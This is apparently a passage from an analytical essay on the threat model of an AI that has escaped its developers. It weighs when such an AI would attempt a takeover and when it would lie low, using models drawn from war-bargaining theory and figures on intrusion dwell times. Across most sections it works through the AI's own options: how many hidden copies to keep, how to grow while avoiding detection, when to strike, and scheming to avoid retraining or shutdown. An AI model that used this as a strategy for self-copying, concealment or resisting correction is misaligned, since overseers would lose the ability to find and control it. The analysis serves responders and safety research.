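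Real cases will usually fall between these extremes. Let c be the chance that finding one copy exposes all the others. Several copies are safer for the AI than one if c is below the value in the table.

| Number of copies | Chance that investigators find at least one | Chance that they find all, if finds are independent | Safer than a single copy if c is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.8% | 0.25% | 50% |
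| 3 | 14% | 0.01% | 35% |
| 10 | 40% | about 1 in 10 trillion | 12.5% |
| 100 | 99.4% | practically zero | 5% |

With a hundred copies, investigators will almost certainly find one, so the AI's survival depends almost entirely on c. That chance is high when the copies share something that investigators can recognize or follow. All copies of Slammer looked alike, so operators could easily block it once they knew what to look for. Copies that depend on a shared machine may also fail together.

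If c is low, though, investigators who find one copy still have a very hard job. Suppose the first find sets off a search with a 50% chance of finding each of the nine other copies, again independently. Such a search would find all nine only about once in 500 tries. To have an even chance of finding all nine, investigators would need a 93% chance of finding each one. A responder who has deleted one copy therefore needs to know how it was connected to any others, because without such a link even a good search will probably miss at least one.

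The arithmetic is a better argument for making two or three copies than for making hundreds. Going from one independent copy to two cuts the risk of elimination from 5% to 0.25%. Going from two to ten cuts it by at most another 0.25 percentage points, but adds 30 percentage points to the chance that people learn there is an AI to look for. It also takes more transfers, any of which someone might notice. An AI that mainly feared one unlucky discovery could make a couple of copies and stop, which would look much like lying low from outside.

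### Falling behind newer models

An escaped model keeps roughly the abilities it had when it left, while developers go on building better models. METR tracks this progress with the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it is as likely to succeed as to fail. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first estimates how long skilled people take over a set of tasks, most of them in software, machine learning and computer security. It then fits a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer.

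The time horizon measures how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long it can run unattended. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model also does not necessarily have a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

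*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks. If a model with that horizon had escaped in November 2026 and the trend continued, the best models would reach 54 hours by early March 2027 and about 270 hours a year after the escape, ten times the escaped model's horizon.

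To estimate this pressure roughly, suppose P is proportional to the AI's horizon divided by that of the best models. P would then fall by about 17.5% a month, so the AI should act immediately, much as a declining state may prefer to fight before its rival outgrows it. Waiting would make sense only if the AI could gain other advantages, such as money or computing power, fast enough to outweigh the decline. At L = 0.1 a month, those advantages alone would have to double its chances about every 2.4 months, which few AIs could manage while staying inconspicuous.

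The doubling time seems fairly reliable for METR's tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time matters more here, because an error that affects all models equally cancels out when comparing an old model with a new one. If the doubling time were 10% shorter than 3.6 months, the best models would be ahead by a factor of about 13 after a year, instead of 10. If it were 10% longer, the factor would be about 8.

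It is less clear that real work follows the same trend. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's results with data from inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. However, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. An escaped model will fall behind on either view, but it may fall behind more slowly on messy practical tasks than the headline figure suggests.

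The weakest step is the one from relative ability to P. Better models reduce the AI's chances only if people use them to search for it or strengthen their defenses, or if a rival AI gets ahead. A company that has not noticed the escape will not be searching, although its ordinary security may still improve. The escaped AI may also improve somewhat. Guan and colleagues found that good supporting software made up for much of what a small model lacked, and their worm could use information published after its model's training ended. An escaped AI might also be able to use newer open models as they appear.

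An escaped AI has the most reason to spread at once if its abilities are close to the best in the world and it cannot add to its resources quietly. An AI that was already well behind when it escaped has no lead to protect, and would probably have little chance of winning an open conflict even on the first day.

### Goals that may not last

An AI that expects its goals to change has another reason to act soon, because its later self may not want the same things. The fullest treatment of this argument is the essay *Can the AI afford to wait?*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. It imagines an AI that has an arbitrary goal its developers never intended and knows it is still in training. The essay argues that waiting for a treacherous turn may be too risky for such an AI, so the first takeover attempt could come from a weaker AI than people expect.

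Training is the main danger to this AI. The AI performs well in training whatever it wants, so training puts no pressure on its goal either to change or to stay the same, and could change it as a side effect of improving something else. The AI could try to protect the goal by steering its own training. This appears to be extremely difficult, though a very capable AI might manage it. If an AI can't do this before it can attempt a takeover, its first attempt may still be hurried.

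Developers could also deliberately correct the AI, or abandon it because another model has overtaken it or the board has fired the chief executive. The essay suggests estimating a yearly "death rate" for AI projects. Its guess is that this rate is lower than the risk from training, but the AI can do less about it.

The AI then has to weigh how fast its goal decays against how fast its chances improve, which is the waiting rule with goal decay included in L. The essay adds that the AI might accept a slightly altered goal in exchange for greater ability. But an AI that accepts one small change may then accept another, and once it is halfway to a very different goal, the remaining change looks small. This argument assumes that AIs will have fixed goals of the kind they would rebel to protect, which one commenter thinks is extremely unlikely.

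Most of these dangers end when the AI escapes. A developer cannot retrain a copy it cannot reach, and canceling the project does not delete that copy. Suppose an AI in the laboratory faces a loss rate of 0.4 a month, of which 0.3 comes from retraining. With a starting P of 0.05 and a growth rate of 0.5, it would act after about three months, when P reached 0.2. If escape removed the 0.3 and changed nothing else, the AI would wait almost nine months, until P reached 0.8. The risk of retraining is therefore a reason to escape early, but an AI that did so would probably be weak and have a good deal to gain from waiting.

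Goal decay could return if the AI retrained itself to keep up with newer models. Retraining would expose it to the same side effects it had feared from its developer, with fewer resources to check the result. If it didn't retrain, it would protect its goal but fall behind. Someone else who obtained a copy might also retrain it. Abandonment by the developer matters less, though it could still hurt an escaped AI that had relied on the developer's machines or on access to other copies there.

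### Acting early by mistake

An AI with poor judgment may act early even when none of these reasons applies. In the comments on *Can the AI afford to wait?*, one commenter thinks some AIs that are barely capable of a takeover will probably try to break out early whether or not it makes sense, while others will wait when they should have acted. Another argues that overconfidence makes premature attempts extremely likely.

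Current models misjudge their own abilities. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict whether they would succeed at tasks, and all were overconfident. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they went along. Some models corrected themselves after failing, but others did not. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, but poor because those estimates were too high. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found gaps of up to 55 percentage points between predicted and actual success. The largest was for a Gemini model that, after finishing its tasks, put its success rate at 77% when it was 22%.

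An error of this size would matter a great deal in a bid for power. If an AI's true P is 0.22, with the same growth rate of 0.5 and a loss rate of 0.1, it should wait about five months, until P reaches 0.8, which would give it an overall chance of success of 47%. If it believes P is already 0.77, it will act after eleven days, with an overall chance of 24%. Nobody has shown that overconfidence on tasks like those in these experiments carries over to a decision like this one. An overconfident AI might also overrate its ability to stay hidden, which would make it wait longer.

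One participant in the same discussion replies that he expects reckless attempts from weaker systems, but thinks an AI with more than about a 5% chance of permanently disempowering humanity would behave quite rationally overall. Such an AI would plausibly understand the world well, since planning a takeover requires a lot of accurate prediction. The commenter who expects AIs to vary agrees, but doubts that the AI would show equally good judgment about its own values and future selves. A decision to wait depends on that judgment, and training may never have rewarded it.

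Both sides could be right about different systems. If so, the attempts people see first will come mostly from AIs with poor judgment, and people should be careful about generalizing from them. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* similarly argues that weaker systems are more likely to misbehave where people can catch and correct them, while more strategic ones can better anticipate the correction. Warning shots, the early failures that alert people to a danger, may therefore become rarer as AI systems become more capable, even if the systems are no safer.

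## The case for lying low

An escaped AI that openly tries to take power and fails will probably never get a second chance, because people would then know about it and its goals and would search for any remaining copies. An AI that waits can still try later. By then it may have better tools, the world will have more computing power, and people will rely on AI for more of what they do, so shutting systems down will be more disruptive.

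*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) restates the argument behind the treacherous turn for any future AI that is smarter than people. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) derives a similar result, that a highly capable AI does better by appearing less capable if people would halt it once they knew how capable it was.

Time could also make a hidden AI harder to find, because people increasingly use AIs to monitor other AIs. In the same paper's model, the monitors come from the population they watch. If a share z of that population is misaligned, the chance of catching a misaligned AI falls from q₀ to q₀(1 − z). For example, if q₀ is 40% and a quarter of the monitors are misaligned, the chance falls to 30%. This assumes misaligned AIs never report one another, though AIs with different goals may have no reason to protect each other.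 Defenders also learn, so the loss rate L could just as well rise.

### Waiting for decades

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy takes the argument furthest in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*. He argues that an AI has no natural lifespan, so it might not mind waiting decades. It could spend that time earning trust and working its way into energy grids, finance, health care and supply chains, while people handed over more decisions for convenience. By the time it moved openly, they would be too dependent on it to resist. Yampolskiy accepts that a sudden takeover is also plausible, but thinks the usual scenarios overlook the advantage of patience.

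An AI with no fixed lifespan still faces the dangers that make up L while it waits. If L is 0.1 a month, the AI has about a one in 26 billion chance of still having the opportunity after twenty years. L would have to be below 0.003 a month for that chance to be even.

An AI would wait for decades only if it grew slowly and was almost perfectly safe while it waited. If it grew quickly, even a very safe AI would act sooner, because it would soon have little left to gain by waiting. With L at 0.1% a month and the growth rate of 0.5 from the earlier examples, an AI that starts with a 5% chance of success would act after about a year and a half, when its chance was above 99%. With a growth rate of only 0.03, it would wait seventeen and a half years, and its overall chance of success would be 78%.

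Slow growth is plausible in Yampolskiy's story, since a society takes a long time to become dependent on anything. But the AI in that story is a trusted system in open use, while an escaped copy has no official part in running the grid. The escaped copy would benefit somewhat if people depended on other AIs, because they would be reluctant to switch off computers on a large scale, but this helps less if investigators only need to switch off a few machines. The trusted AI has a different problem. Developers replace their models often, so over several decades its goals would have to survive in a long line of successors.

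### Conditions for patience to pay

Carlsmith's report sets out conditions under which scheming would be a good strategy for an AI, and most of them apply, with small changes, to an AI that has already escaped.

For lying low to work, the AI's goals must last until its opportunity comes. An escaped AI is safe from its developer's retraining, but its goals might drift in use. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) tested this with AI agents that managed a simulated hedge fund. The agents had instructions to maximize profit, while news and stakeholder messages pushed them to favor low-emission companies. Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to its goal almost perfectly. The researchers then had the other models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, and showed them its record. Several of them continued the drift. Across all the stock-trading experiments,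 only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drifting.

These goals came from written instructions, and a goal instilled by training may be more stable. But an escaped AI that survived by passing its records to other models, perhaps weaker ones, could end up pursuing a different goal. Menon and colleagues point out that this weakness currently protects people, because an agent that cannot hold a goal for long cannot carry out a long deception.

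The AI must also care about outcomes far enough in the future. Carlsmith imagines a model that wants gold coins over the next six months but cannot escape for at least a year, so it has no reason to scheme for the escape. An AI whose interest in the future fades gradually will still wait, but for less time. If it values a success six months from now half as much as one today, the effect is the same as adding nearly 0.12 a month to L. The AI that would have waited 8.7 months at L = 0.1 then waits about 6.4.

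People who write about scheming often assume that an AI would value a success in a million years as much as one tomorrow. Carlsmith finds the arguments for this assumption fairly weak, but adds that an AI may not need much patience if progress is fast. There is little evidence about the time preferences of real models. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) gave language models choices between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger sum later. A consistent chooser becomes more willing to wait as the reward for waiting grows, but most of the models showed no such pattern. Some of the models were quite small, and choices about $25 or $85 may be a poor guide to how an AI would treat its main goal. Still, the result does not support the idea that models are patient by default.

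Lying low makes sense only if a later attempt is likely enough to succeed and would advance the AI's own goals enough. Carlsmith describes a model at a second-tier laboratory that foresees a general AI uprising in a few years. It could survive until then and join in, but many other AIs with different values would join too, and it might get a small share of the power or none. If waiting raised the chance of success from 20% to 80% but cut the AI's share of the power from all of it to a fifth, its expected share would fall from 20% to 16%.

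Finally, waiting has to offer the AI more than anything else it could do. Carlsmith compares two models that care about paperclips. The first wants as many as possible. It could make a dozen now, before its developers caught and modified it, or take a tiny chance of making 10⁷⁰ after a takeover, and it would strongly prefer the tiny chance. The second wants at least one paperclip. A takeover would let it build spares and check its work forever, but these extras are worth little once it has a dozen, so it has no good reason to give up the dozen for a small chance of getting them.

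### Content with freedom or in need of a takeover

The second paperclip model is unambitious, and people may find such an AI much less dangerous after an escape. Carlsmith distinguishes AIs that would be satisfied with escape alone from those that need a takeover. The first kind might want only a brief burst of activity outside its developer's control, or might be happy to roam the internet while people still run the world. For the second kind, escape is worth little unless a takeover follows.

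Power would be useful for most goals, but that alone doesn't show that an AI will try to seize it, and discussions of AI risk often make this leap too quickly. As Carlsmith notes, most people would cross the street to collect a check for a billion dollars, but few try to found a billion-dollar company, because the attempt is costly and usually fails. For an AI that people can still overpower, attempting a takeover is more like founding the company than collecting the check.

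An AI that only wants to go on existing quietly may be just as silent as one that needs to take over and is waiting for a better chance. A responder cannot tell the two apart by their silence, so evidence about the model's goals from before the escape matters more.

Even an AI that wanted only to be left alone might come to see a takeover as the way to secure its freedom, because that freedom is insecure while it depends on staying hidden. Trying would make sense if a takeover had become easy or if investigators were closing in. Otherwise, the attempt would put the AI's freedom at risk.

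### Hiding while growing

An AI that needs a takeover benefits from waiting only if its chances improve in the meantime. Alexey Turchin's *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI* argues that improving them is hard because the AI has three conflicting tasks. It must hide from people and other AIs, improve itself to gain an advantage over those AIs, and gather money, allies and computing power. Large training runs and gathering resources would both make it easier to notice, and gathering resources would also take effort away from self-improvement. Turchin compares a rogue AI to an ordinary AI startup that must also hide its owner and its final goals.

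Turchin accepts that the AI could plan separate periods of hiding, improving and gathering resources. This would work if other AI projects stopped advancing, but they continue to advance, and the plan takes longer than the same work would with unlimited computing power. He thinks the strongest competitor would be an AI that pretended to be aligned and made a pact with the owner of a large AI company. That AI could use the company's computers and would not need to hide.

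One commenter replies that large training runs can be secret, giving the example of the AI companies SSI and Thinking Machines, whose training runs outsiders know nothing about. Turchin calls this a good point, but answers that data center providers presumably know who their customers are. That answer seems right as far as it goes, because a known company can keep its work confidential much more easily than a customer can hide what it is. That answer would be weaker if the AI had a powerful human ally, but the AI would then also depend on that person's silence.

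Extending the waiting model slightly shows how much the conflict matters. Suppose the AI can choose its growth rate g, and faster growth makes it easier to find, so that L = 0.02 + 2g². As before, it starts with a 5% chance of success.

| Growth rate g (per month) | Loss rate L (per month) | Months of waiting | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 59 | 0.11 |
| 0.10 | 0.04 | 34 | 0.16 |
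| 0.25 | 0.145 | 10 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.05 |

The AI does best by growing slowly for almost three years, which triples its overall chance of success. So patience still helps the AI, even though the conflict between the tasks slows it down.

Competition from newer models can give an escaped AI reason to act at once. If newer models reduced its odds of success as fast as METR's time horizons are growing, by about 17.5% a month, an AI growing at 0.10 would have worse odds every month. Growing faster wouldn't help, because the risk of discovery would rise too quickly, so it would do best to act immediately. If newer models reduced its odds only a quarter as fast, the AI would do best to grow at about 0.16 and wait about 21 months, which would give it an overall 8% chance of success. Turchin's objection is therefore strong against an AI that has to keep up with the best models, but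 weaker against one that could succeed with an older model's abilities, for instance because people's defenses had hardly improved.

### Whether people would see the danger coming

Two stories published in 2025 have shaped how people picture a patient AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, an AI called Sable develops its own goals while working on hard mathematical problems and eventually turns on humanity. In the scenario *AI 2027*, each new model looks better on safety tests while its hidden misalignment gets worse. Both usefully illustrate how a long deception might unfold, but the writers chose the endings, so the stories are not evidence that such a deception would succeed.

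In *a non review of if anyone builds it everyone dies* (2025), Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, disputes the idea that AIs would give no warning. He expects any tendency to act covertly to change gradually from one generation of models to the next, so people would see failures of growing size long before an AI could take over the world. For the deception to work, AIs would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. There would also be many copies, from several companies, so some would slip up even if each one judged its chances correctly.

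The arithmetic supports Barak's argument when a model has many chances to slip. If occasions were independent, a model that hid its intentions successfully on 99.9% of them would have a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 without a slip, and almost no chance of getting through 10,000. A widely used model goes through far more than that, but an escaped copy that does very little may not. His argument therefore gives more reason to expect warnings before an escape than to expect an escaped copy to reveal itself.

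In the discussion under the post, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agrees that people will probably be able to study scheming in advance, but thinks this could easily go wrong. He describes a case in which AIs can reliably hide above some level of ability, X, but can collectively win only above a much higher level, Y. Every scheming model between the two levels would look harmless. Researchers could study only schemers below X, which are worse at hiding and may differ in other ways from those above it. With a model just below X, they might not be able to tell whether a remedy had removed the scheming or only made the model a little better at concealing it. Greenblatt calls this situation fairly pessimistic but not totally implausible.

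Another participant, who worked on a study of scheming with Barak, expects the observed rate of misbehavior to fall to zero as models become more aware of their situation and receive more safety training. This would look like progress whether or not the models had actually become safer. Barak accepts that scheming and collusion are among the harder things to study, but thinks researchers can still learn something useful from current models, even if they learn that the problem is getting worse.

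Another comment shows how a gradual growth in ability could produce a sudden change in behavior. In its example, an AI's estimate of its chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and it will make an attempt when the estimate reaches 23%. It does nothing unusual for the first 22 days. If its developer could make it overestimate its chance by five points, it would make the attempt on day 18, when its true chance was 18%. The developer would probably learn what the AI was planning, but at considerable risk. A different commenter doubts that such tests would prove much, because a real opportunity to take over is hard to fake.

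Greenblatt also considers the case where scheming AIs are perfectly allied, so that each would be as happy for a later model to take over as to do so itself. A model could then leave the attempt to its successors, even if it would never be strong enough itself. Barak had called it unlikely that a model would care only about taking over, identify with future models and lie low until they arrived.

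*A "weak" AGI may attempt an unlikely-to-succeed takeover* explains that an AI has much less reason to leave a takeover to later AIs if they are extremely unlikely to create a world it values. It may then try something desperate itself. Suppose its own chance of success is 2% and a successor's would be 50%. Leaving the attempt to the successor is better if the AI values the successor's victory more than 4% as much as its own. That is a low bar for two models with similar training and goals. But the goals have to be similar, and Carlsmith notes that an earlier model may lack both the knowledge and the opportunity to shape the goals of later ones.

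An escaped AI that was counting on its successors would have an extra reason to stay quiet, because developers who discovered it might change how they train the next model. Such an AI could wait even if it had no prospect of growing stronger itself.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reports that experts still disagree about whether people would be likely to detect a misaligned AI before it took control. If Barak is right and the escaped model tends to act covertly, responders should be able to find signs of this in the copies still in the laboratory and in earlier models. If Greenblatt is right, a clean record is reassuring only for a model too weak to hide reliably, and nobody knows how capable a model must be to do that.

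### How long human intruders stay hidden

Computer intrusions offer the best measurements of how long an opponent can go undetected. The security company Mandiant publishes a yearly median "dwell time", the number of days an intruder spends in a network before anyone detects it. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Korean workers who take IT jobs under false pretenses.

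The overall figure includes intruders who don't try to hide for long. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) says that in 44% of ransomware cases, the attackers told the victim, since they wanted to be paid. The espionage figure is therefore a better comparison for an AI that lies low. If an intruder is equally likely to be discovered on any day, the espionage median of 122 days corresponds to a loss rate of about 0.17 a month. At that rate, the AI with a growth rate of 0.5 in the earlier examples would wait about seven months. The overall median of 14 days corresponds to a loss rate of 1.5 a month, at which the AI would not wait at all.

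Some intruders stay hidden much longer. Those who used a program called BRICKSTORM went undetected for an average of 393 days. Many companies keep their records for only 90 days, so by the time they found the intruders, they could no longer tell how the break-in had started or how far it had spread.

Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the United States government attributes to China, is the closest human parallel to an AI waiting for the right time to act. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), which the American cybersecurity agency issued with the NSA, the FBI and other partners, reports that the group had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. The victims were mainly in communications, energy, transport and water. After getting in, the group did very little except learn about the networks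 and renew its access, sometimes returning to the same organizations over several years. Its choice of targets did not fit ordinary spying, and the agencies concluded with high confidence that it was preparing to disrupt essential services if a major crisis or conflict with the United States broke out.

Volt Typhoon shows that a capable group can stay hidden for years while holding its access in reserve. Waiting was still risky, because investigators found the group before the crisis it was apparently preparing for. A state can replace staff and tools and continue its campaign after losing access to one network, but an escaped AI with only one or two copies could lose everything through a single discovery. The AI also needs a suitable computer whenever it runs, while a human intruder does most of the thinking outside the hacked network.

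All these figures leave out the intruders that nobody found. Suppose there are 200 intruders. Half are careless, and investigators find all of them, after a median of 14 days. The other half are careful, and investigators find only ten, each after about a year. The published median would be about 16 days, although investigators missed 90 of the 200 intruders. If they improved and found 40 of the careful intruders, the median would rise to about 24 days. A longer median can therefore mean that investigators have become better at finding old intrusions. Mandiant attributes the rise in 2025 largely to the number of long espionage and North Korean cases it handled. There may have been more such cases, victims may have found more of them, or both.

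Mandiant's figures are also somewhat biased in the other direction. They cover targeted attacks that Mandiant investigated, so they omit many minor intrusions that companies stopped by themselves within minutes. Knowing this does little to help estimate the number of careful intruders, which remains unknown.

The same problem will be worse at first for escaped AIs, because capable ones have not existed for long. A model released in June 2026 could have been at large for at most six months by December, even if it escaped on its first day. Every case found early on will therefore be short, even if some escaped AIs can hide for years.

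## How human responses and the option of bargaining change the choice

The loss rate L depends largely on how hard people search. An escaped AI that understands this will time its bid for power partly by what it expects people to do, and responders who understand the AI can take that into account in their plans. Both sides might also prefer a deal to a fight, if either could trust the other to keep it.

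### What better detection does

If the AI in the earlier example, which starts with a 5% chance of success, knows that L has risen from 0.1 to 0.45 a month, it makes its bid when P is 0.1 instead of 0.8. Its overall chance of success then falls from 0.34 to 0.05.

People would therefore see more and earlier attempts, but far fewer would succeed. The table shows what would happen on average to 100 such AIs, in rounded figures.

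| Loss rate L (per month) | Successful bids | Failed bids | AIs that lose their chance before trying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 34 | 8 | 58 |
| 0.25 | 11 | 11 | 77 |
| 0.35 | 7 | 16 | 77 |
| 0.45 | 5 | 46 | 49 |
| 0.475 or more | 5 | 95 | 0 |

As detection improves, the total number of attempts first falls from 42 to about 23, because investigators find more of the waiting AIs. Attempts then rise steeply because the AIs wait less. Above L = 0.475 the AIs don't wait at all, so searching harder makes no difference. To reduce successes below five, people would have to lower P by strengthening whatever the AIs would attack.

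A government that judged its detection program by the number of attacks might regret raising L from 0.35 to 0.45, since attempts more than double. That increase prevents only two successes per hundred AIs and causes 30 more failures, so it is worthwhile only if a failed attempt does less than about 6% as much harm as a successful one. The whole rise from 0.1 to 0.45 is much easier to justify, because it leaves people better off unless a failure does more than about three-quarters as much harm as a success. If success means that people lose control for good, most failures would fall well below both thresholds, but an attempt that killed a large part of the population before people stopped it might not.

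Better detection can also prompt a bid from an AI that would otherwise have stayed hidden. Suppose P, the chance that a bid succeeds, has levelled off at 0.3, and each month of freedom is worth 4% as much to the AI as winning. If L, the monthly chance of being caught, is 0.1, hiding is worth 40% as much as winning. That is better than a 30% chance of winning, so the AI never makes a bid. If better detection raises L to 0.45, hiding is worth only about 9% as much as winning, so the AI makes a bid at once, with a 30% chance of success.

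This assumes the AI knows L. Since an AI that underestimates L does worse than one that overestimates it, people would do better to raise L in secret than to pretend to have raised it. But other companies cannot look for signs that nobody has told them about. A cautious AI would also suspect that people were hiding their best methods.

### Why a declining side strikes first

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so both could do better by dividing it peacefully. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) gives two main reasons why rational states that understand this still fight. They may misjudge each other's strength or resolve, since each has an incentive to misrepresent its own, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep an agreement that both would prefer to war.

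Preventive war comes from the second problem. Suppose state A would have a 30% chance of winning a war against state B this year but a 60% chance from next year on, and war would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over. If B attacks now, it can expect 70% of the remaining four-fifths, or 56% of the original total, every year. If B waits, A can demand 48% from next year on, which is what A could then expect from a war, and B will be left with 52%. A could let B have everything this year and promise to demand less than 48% afterwards, but B knows that A will have no reason to keep the promise once it is stronger. B will therefore reject even that offer and attack now if it values each year's share at more than about 92% as much as the previous year's.

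Fearon stresses that B fears the peace it will have to accept, not a later attack by A. He thinks this kind of fear made German leaders more willing to risk war in 1914, when Russia was growing stronger. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise.

Powell (2006), *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the same mechanism explains several kinds of war. Sides that cannot make binding agreements fight when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what they would save by keeping the peace. In the simplest case, with a single shift and very patient sides, the threshold is d/(1 − d), where d is the share that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth, the shift must exceed 25 percentage points, as it does in the example. If war destroys half, no shift is large enough. A slow shift is less dangerous than a fast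 one because the stronger side can collect most of the benefits for a long time before it weakens.

A large advantage from striking first has a similar effect, since a side that holds back hands that advantage to the other. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back but prefer peace to a duel. Rivals often learn to cooperate through repeated dealings, but that doesn't help here, because a dead gunslinger cannot retaliate. Similarly, an escaped AI with only one copy cannot punish people for breaking a promise once they have deleted that copy.

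### Which side is declining

The theory predicts that the side whose position is getting worse will act soon and the other will wait. If the AI is gaining strength, people have reason to search as hard as they can now, even if they must suspend services to do it, while the AI has reason to wait. If newer models or better defenses are overtaking the AI, it should act soon, and people can contain it and wait while their position improves.

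Hiding complicates the first case. State B can attack state A because it knows where A is and roughly how strong A will become. People cannot attack an AI they cannot find, and they may not know it exists. So a rising AI doesn't need people to trust its promises as long as it stays hidden. Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving up some of its new strength. A hidden AI would gain nothing by doing this, because nobody would see it do so.

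Responders will often be unsure whether a delay will help or hurt them. An AI with a growth rate of 0.5 multiplies its odds of success by about 4.5 in three months. An AI whose chance of success falls by 17.5% a month, the earlier rough estimate of the pressure from newer models, loses about 44% of that chance in the same time. Knowing how close the AI was to the best models when it escaped, and whether it can get money or computing power, would help responders judge which case they face.

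Newer models weaken an escaped AI only if they work for people. If they are misaligned too, AIs as a group are gaining on people while the escaped AI falls behind the other AIs. People and the escaped AI would then both be growing weaker relative to the newer models, which would give both reason to hurry. They might even have reason to cooperate against the newer models, if the escaped AI didn't share those models' goals.

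According to Powell, fighting can also make sense without a shift in power, because guarding against a threat forever can cost more than one attempt to remove it. Suppose that permanent monitoring would cost a company the equivalent of $100 million today, while a $60 million search has an 80% chance of making the monitoring unnecessary. Searching would cost $80 million on average, including the 20% chance that the company still has to pay for monitoring. This gives people a reason to strike hard even at an AI that isn't growing, although a visible search might prompt it to act first.

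### When peace is unstable

Saklakov models an AI that confronts its overseers either at once or never. In the second part of the model, people also choose whether to trust the AI or shut it down first, and the AI can cooperate or fight. If the AI would gain by fighting people who trust it, people cannot safely trust it and will try to shut it down. An AI that expects this has no reason to cooperate. If the AI would lose by fighting, peace can last, because neither side does better by breaking it.

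Saklakov extends the first result to an AI that would neither gain nor lose, and concludes that no stable peace exists there either. The conclusion is weaker in this borderline case, because peace is still an equilibrium by the usual definition, meaning that neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. Peace fails only if people refuse to rely on an indifferent AI.

A peace that satisfies Saklakov's condition can still be fragile. In his main example, if the AI loses 50 units through confrontation, fighting is worth 49 units and cooperating is worth 50.25, so peace is possible. But if nervous overseers raise the risk of shutdown from 1% to 1.1% per step, the value of cooperating falls to about 47.9, so the AI does better by fighting. Saklakov mentions this kind of feedback but keeps the AI's incentive fixed in his analysis.

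His result assumes that victory is certain and comes with a fixed loss, that one AI faces one human authority, and that each side knows the other's incentives. These assumptions fit an escaped AI poorly, because it might fail and people might be unable to find it. With a 5% chance of success, it would be worse off fighting today, so it meets the condition for peace. If its chance later rose above the break-even point of about 51% worked out earlier, it would be better off fighting. People who foresee this have the same reason to act early that a declining state has.

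People would also need to know that the AI stood to lose by fighting. Saklakov argues that working this out for a complex system could take more computation than anyone can manage.

The philosopher Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) applies Fearon's theory to AIs whose abilities are roughly human and whose goals conflict with people's. Goldstein accepts that most conflicts never become wars, but argues that several of the usual reasons for peace may be missing in this case.

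The two sides could easily disagree about who would win. Suppose that an AI puts its chance of winning at 70%, people put the AI's chance at 40%, and war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake. The AI then wants at least 56% and people want at least 48%, so no division satisfies both. Goldstein expects such disagreements because test scores are a poor measure of fighting strength and people and AIs have never fought a war. People may also assume that they cannot lose to a machine. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* raises a similar worry about rival countries, which can count each other's missiles but cannot measure each other's AI capabilities. If an AI has escaped, people may not know that it exists, and then they cannot bargain with it.

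Goldstein also expects AI progress to cause large and sudden shifts in power, and some agreements would cause such a shift themselves. An AI that accepts an off-switch gives up much of its ability to insist on the rest of the deal, and so does an escaped AI that reveals its location.

A war with an escaped AI might be hard to limit. Human enemies have sometimes limited their wars by respecting an obvious line, such as a coastline or the taboo on nuclear weapons. An AI may have no cities, civilians or territory, which would leave fewer lines that both sides would recognize.

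Goldstein discusses AIs that can together compete with human states, which a single escaped copy cannot do. In theory, a copy this weak should settle for little. If it had to fight today with a 5% chance of winning, and war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, it should accept any offer worth more than 4% of the original stakes. But an AI that can hide doesn't have to fight today, so it would compare any offer with what it could gain by waiting.

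### Alternatives to a takeover

In the forum discussion about whether an AI can wait, one commenter argues that takeover should not be treated as a misaligned AI's default aim. The commenter reasons that people rarely consider taking over the world, and that an AI weaker than everyone else combined would probably look for less risky ways to get what it wanted. The original poster agrees that takeover is much less attractive when it is unlikely to succeed.

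An escaped AI might try to trade, negotiate openly, surrender in return for agreed treatment, or live unnoticed. Trade and negotiation would involve less deception than a takeover plot, since the AI could admit that its goals differed from people's. Living unnoticed requires no agreement, but it leaves the AI exposed to L for as long as it stays hidden.

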